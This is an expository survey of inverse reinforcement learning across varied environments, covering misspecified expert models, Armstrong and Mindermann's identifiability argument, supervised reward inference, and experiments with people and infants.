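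Some methods do not assume that the reward is the same in every environment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives the agent a different reward in each of two or more environments and assumes that it incurs a penalty for gathering information. The paper derives linear inequalities that hold if and only if the agent's actions fit this model. A violation therefore rules out the model, but when the inequalities hold, they yield a range of possible rewards instead of a single one.

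### Experts who misjudge the environment

An expert may not know about a change that the learner can see. Suppose somebody unlocks a door on the direct route to a goal worth 1, making that route worth 0.9. The expert doesn't know the door is unlocked and takes a detour that arrives at step 8, worth 0.48. A learner that assumes an informed, optimal expert concludes that walking through the doorway carries a penalty of more than 0.42. If the detour in the next layout arrives at step 12 and the expert still doesn't know about the unlocked door, the inferred penalty rises to more than 0.59. The error grows with more environments until the expert discovers that the door is unlocked and starts using it.

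Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, treat the expert's behaviour as nearly optimal under the dynamics the expert believes in. They first estimate these believed dynamics by finding the ones that best explain the expert's actions on tasks with known rewards. They then use them, in place of the true dynamics, to infer the reward in a new task.

Inferring a person's beliefs about what their actions do requires more than one known task. If the person walks to only one target, every action can be explained by a belief that it leads straight there. Several targets rule out this explanation, because one set of beliefs has to account for the walks to all of them. Varying the rewards helps identify fixed beliefs, much as varying the dynamics helps identify a fixed reward. In simulations, the estimated beliefs became more accurate as the number of tasks grew. Standard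 inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the rewards of a simulated user with false beliefs, but succeeded once it used the estimated beliefs.

Reddy and colleagues assume that the expert's beliefs don't change during the demonstrations. This assumption is reasonable for someone who has practised with an awkward robot arm, but not for a beginner. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an expert who is still learning, and prove guarantees for some methods and impossibility results for other cases. This problem is more pressing when environments vary, because the expert may have to learn each one. Five demonstrations in each of ten mazes may include ten periods of learning, compared with one for fifty demonstrations in a single maze.

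### Habit

If the expert acts from habit, the environments that are usually most informative can be the most misleading. In the two-button world, the expert wants to be in B, so it presses "switch" in A and "stay" in B 71.1% of the time. Swapping the buttons' functions was the most revealing change because an expert who re-plans, instead of acting from habit, reverses its choices.

Suppose instead that the expert keeps pressing the same buttons out of habit. The equations for the two environments then have only one solution, up to a constant, in which the expert prefers pressing "switch" to "stay" by 0.90 in A and "stay" to "switch" by 0.90 in B. The expert actually doesn't care about the buttons. The learner can't detect this error from these demonstrations, because the inferred reward fits the behavior in both environments perfectly and will fit it in any others where the habit persists.

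A learner that allows only rewards for states would detect the problem. The original environment implies that B is worth 1 more than A, and the one with swapped buttons implies that A is worth 1 more than B, so no reward fits both. The restriction helps here because it leaves fewer ways to explain a mistake away.

### The wrong amount of randomness

In the earlier lava example, the goal is worth 1, the lava is worth −1, and the expert has β = 5. When the lava is on the short route, the expert takes the detour 98.4% of the time if it reaches the goal at step 4, and 88.8% of the time if it reaches the goal at step 12. Suppose the learner observes these frequencies exactly and infers the reward for lava using an assumed value of β.

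| β assumed by the learner | Inferred from the board with the short detour | Inferred from the board with the long detour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.32 | −2.66 |
| 5 (correct) | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 20 | −0.38 | −0.69 |

A learner that assumes the expert is careless must infer that the hazard is very bad to explain such consistent detours. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) describes the general pattern, in which the learner infers larger differences between rewards the more random it assumes the expert to be. Any value of β fits the behavior on one board, but only the correct value leads to the same inferred reward on both, so here variety exposes the error and also corrects it. This requires that the goal's value is known and that the expert is equally careful on both boards.

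The learner may also assume the wrong formula for the expert's choices. In the earlier choice between two doors, the entropy-regularised expert goes 60% of the time to the room where all four moves bring a reward of 9, although the other room has a move that brings 10. A learner that assumes the expert is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the moves in the four-move room are worth about 0.39 more than the best move in the other. Removing three of the four moves exposes the error, because the expert then chooses that room only 27% of the time instead of the predicted 60%.

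Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that a wrong expert model almost always leads to a wrong reward. For example, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues explain in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) that assuming Boltzmann rationality leads to the right optimal policies only if the real expert takes optimal actions most often, which the expert at the doors doesn't do. They also cite a proof by Hong and colleagues that, when actions are continuous, arbitrarily small errors in the expert model can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the reward's parameters.

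### The wrong amount of patience

An expert's discount factor is harder to check. On the small board, g is worth 5 and is three moves away, while G is worth 10 and is five moves away. An expert with γ = 0.6 goes to g. A learner that knows the value of g but assumes γ = 0.9 concludes that G is worth less than 6.17. On another board, G is only one move further than g and the expert goes to G, so the learner concludes that G is worth more than 5.56. Both bounds can hold at once, so these two demonstrations don't reveal that the learner has the wrong discount factor.

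The learner now has a narrow range, and the true value is far outside it. More boards of this kind won't help, because an expert with γ = 0.9 and a G worth 6 would make the same choices as the real expert at every distance. Changing the noise would expose the error. Suppose the goals are equally far away, but the route to G succeeds only 60% of the time and otherwise ends the episode with nothing. The real expert takes the gamble, because its expected value before discounting is 6 and the other goal is worth 5, but the learner predicts that the expert will refuse.

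*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies several experts who share the same reward and dynamics but have different, unknown discount factors. If the factors are known, two such experts can be enough to identify the reward. In a toy problem where they were unknown, every pair of discount factors tested had its own reward that reproduced both experts' policies exactly. About 40% of these rewards transferred badly, with an error above 0.5 on new tasks, so a perfect fit to two experts was poor evidence that the reward was right.

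In all three test problems, when a third expert was added, a search over discount factors in steps of 0.01 found that only the true ones fitted. Each expert adds one equation for every state and action, but only one unknown value per state and one unknown discount factor. However, the search used the experts' exact policies. With policies estimated from a few demonstrations, many neighbouring discount factors would probably fit too.

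Yao and colleagues' practical algorithms search over discount factors and look for a suitable reward at each one. In the toy problem, one algorithm estimated the three factors at roughly 0, 0.35 and 1, which was the right order but not the right values. Its reward still transferred well, with an average error of 0.009. The other algorithm misjudged the reward of one state and had an average error of 0.21. Yao and colleagues also prove that choosing the rewards and discount factors with the highest likelihood can fail, because that combination may not reproduce the experts' policies.

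### When the learner has the wrong map

A learner that is wrong about the dynamics can infer that the expert dislikes a path when the expert is only avoiding a risk. Suppose the direct route to a goal worth 1 runs beside lava worth −10, and on a wet board the expert slips into the lava 10% of the time. The route is then worth −0.1, so the expert takes a detour that arrives at step 8. If the learner thinks the path is safe, it concludes that the path itself has a reward below −0.42. On a dry board, the expert would use the path even if a detour arrived at step 3, which requires a reward above −0.09. These two bounds contradict each other, which reveals the mistake. But if every board is wet and the learner always assumes the path is safe, no such contradiction appears, and longer detours only lower the reward it infers for the path.

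One remedy is to estimate the dynamics and the reward together. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) uses the expert's choices as evidence about both. In the paper's test, a simulated traveller crossed a map made from a satellite image. Moves succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in forest, so the traveller had to weigh shortcuts through the forest against longer, more reliable routes. A traveller who avoids the forest provides evidence that walking there is difficult, even if the learner has few recorded steps there.

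The joint method needed fewer demonstrations than methods that estimated the dynamics first, and it predicted behaviour better on a second map. The traveller might also have avoided the forest out of dislike, but the reward in this test had only two features, image brightness and the goal, which left the learner little room for that explanation. Herman and colleagues also assumed that the traveller knew the true dynamics. When Reddy and colleagues tried a variant of the method on a user with false beliefs about the dynamics, it beat random guessing but did much worse than a method that learned those beliefs from known tasks.

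Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013), in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, avoid modelling the dynamics by estimating action values directly from the recorded steps. Their methods were competitive with several that were given the dynamics. But their aim was a better policy for the same task, and action values from one environment can't be carried over directly to another.

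Sometimes the expert knows which environment it is in and the learner doesn't. Vuorio and colleagues built a small loop in which the expert takes one of two routes to a reward of 2 and then returns to the start. One route has no penalty but isn't always open, and the other has a penalty of 1. A learner that pools all the episodes has to make the penalized route attractive to explain why the expert uses it so often, and more episodes only reinforce this error. When the learner inferred which version of the loop each demonstration came from, a policy trained on its inferred reward did as well as one trained on the true reward. The inference in these experiments was exact, which real data wouldn't allow.

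Even a correct reward can be incomplete if the expert knows something the imitator doesn't. In another example from Vuorio and colleagues, one door hides gold with a reward of 10 and the other hides a tiger with a reward of −100. Listening for the tiger carries a penalty of 1, but the expert knows where the tiger is and never listens. An imitator that picks doors at random loses 45 on average before discounting. Demonstrations do not reveal the listening penalty in any environment where the expert already knows the tiger's location, so Vuorio and colleagues supply it as a prior. If the penalty is set too low, their agent listens forever, and if it is set too high, the agent opens a door too soon. An expert who didn't know where the tiger was could demonstrate when listening is worthwhile.

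### Can behaviour separate preferences from irrationality?

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that the problem is more fundamental than any of these premises. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The pair (p, R) explains a policy π if p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, so behaviour puts no limit on the reward without assumptions about the planner.

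The obvious response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They then describe three explanations that take little more code than the policy itself:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π whatever the reward.
- The person gets a reward for each action that π prescribes, and the planner looks only one step ahead.
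- The person gets a penalty for each action that π prescribes, and the planner always picks the worst action.

No explanation can be much simpler than these, because any planner and reward that explain the policy also provide a short way to compute it. Also, if a planner p and a reward R explain the behaviour, so do the reward −R and a planner that reverses the sign of its reward before applying p. This second explanation is about as simple as the first, but a robot that adopted it would try to give people the opposite of what they want.

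Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that a sensible account of a person is much more complicated. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. The sign reversal doesn't depend on this argument, which is a conjecture supported by examples and by the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality.

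Armstrong and Mindermann say that watching the person in many environments doesn't necessarily help, but their theorems concern a single environment. Varying the environment weakens part of their argument. If the expert turns left at a junction in one maze and right at the same junction in another, a one-step planner with a fixed reward for turning left can't explain both choices. That rules out the explanations based on rewarding or penalising each prescribed action, provided the expert re-plans and the reward can't depend on which maze the expert is in. If the expert acts from habit, these explanations remain possible, as the swapped-buttons example showed.

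No amount of variety in the environments rules out the other explanations. A planner that ignores the reward can contain a single rule that covers every maze, and that rule can be as compact as the true planner and reward combined. The sign reversal works in each environment separately, so the reversed explanation makes the same predictions as the original in all of them.

One reply is that the argument would also imply that a preference for simplicity fails in physics. Physicists can split their observations into laws and starting conditions in absurd ways, yet that preference serves them well. This casts some doubt on the claim that the sensible explanation must be much more complicated than the degenerate ones. The analogy is limited, though, because a physicist can use either of two theories that make identical predictions, while a robot that has to help someone must choose between R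 and −R.

In practice, nobody has to start without assumptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann agree. People often reach similar judgements about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, which the paper calls normative assumptions. A Boltzmann-rational expert model is one, and it immediately rules out the sign reversal. A task with a known reward can also rule it out. If we know that someone wants coffee and they walk to the coffee machine, their planner isn't picking the worst action. The argument therefore shows that inference across environments needs some information from outside the demonstrations, not that it is hopeless.

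### Learning the link from examples

Supervised Reward Inference gets this extra information from examples of behaviour labelled with the rewards behind it. Schwarzer and colleagues train one neural network to summarise a set of recorded trajectories and another to predict the reward of any state from that summary. Training minimises the squared error between the predicted and true rewards. The method does not assume that people try to maximise anything.

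This allows the learner to use behaviour that isn't an attempt at the task. In a simulated pick-and-place task, the demonstrations showed a robot arm only reaching towards the goal. Training on the learned rewards scored 0.82, where 1 means reaching the goal and 0 means getting no closer. Training on the true reward scored 0.90, and ordinary imitation methods scored zero or less. In a simpler reaching task, some demonstrations aimed consistently at the wrong place, even at the mirror image of the goal. The method still did well as long as the goal could be inferred from the wrong place.

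Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a good enough network, the predictions approach the posterior mean reward. In practice, the amount of data matters a great deal. With misleading demonstrations of the pick-and-place task, training on 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each gave a score of 0.02, while training on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each gave 0.78. The learned reward sometimes had false peaks where there were gaps in the labelled states, and the robot exploited them.

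The method replaces assumptions about the expert with the assumption that new behaviour comes from the same source as the training examples. This is a serious limitation when the environment varies, because moving a wall changes how the same person pursues the same goal. A network trained on one layout may therefore infer the wrong goal from behaviour in another. The training examples would have to cover varied environments, and the network would need input identifying the current one. The robot tests varied the goal but not the dynamics.

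People also depart from the optimal route on purpose when they are teaching. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, give the example of a teacher who wants a blue block next to a green one, when the green block is already beside a red one. Moving the blue block to the green one would leave it unclear which neighbour matters, so a good teacher moves the green block to the blue one. A learner that expects efficient behaviour might infer that green and red must be kept apart. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained artificial teachers to make their goals easy to infer, and found that learners improved faster, especially with few demonstrations.

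### People, infants and animals

Most experiments on varied environments use programs rather than people as experts, as Schwarzer and colleagues did for their misleading demonstrations. *MAGICAL* has human demonstrations, but they start from a single arrangement in each task. Scobee and Sastry recorded 16 volunteers with and without an obstacle, a rare case where the same kind of behaviour was observed before and after a real change. Liu and Lin's airline data also come from real decisions, but conditions varied too little to determine the payoffs.

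Reddy and colleagues tested their account of false beliefs on 12 people who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to one of nine possible landing sites. The players often crashed as if they underestimated gravity. The researchers estimated that the players believed the game was slower than it was. A program then worked out what each player expected an action to do and chose the action whose real effect came closest. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

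The experiment shows that the estimated beliefs were useful, but not that the players held them. People with slow reactions would also play as if the game were slower, and the assistance may have helped them simply by reducing the craft's average speed by 30%. The study didn't test whether a learner can infer what people want by watching them in different environments, because the game's physics never changed between landing sites and the researchers already knew the rewards.

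Researchers have studied infants to learn how people solve the inference problem. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark uses short animations in which an agent repeatedly moves to the same object. The object then appears somewhere else, to test whether the viewer expects the agent to follow it or return to the old place, and so whether the viewer attaches the reward to a kind of object or to a location. Eleven-month-old infants expected the agent to pursue the object, judging by how long they looked at each outcome, while the neural networks tested did not match the infants' expectations. Infants apparently bring an assumption about goals that the networks hadn't learned from their training videos. However, the result concerns only observers, who watched animated agents with goals chosen by the researchers.

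Studies of animals are even scarcer, even though modelling human and animal learning was one of Ng and Russell's two reasons for studying the inverse problem (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). An experimenter can't tell an animal what to want, but can change its environment by moving its food or blocking its path, and watch whether it finds another way.
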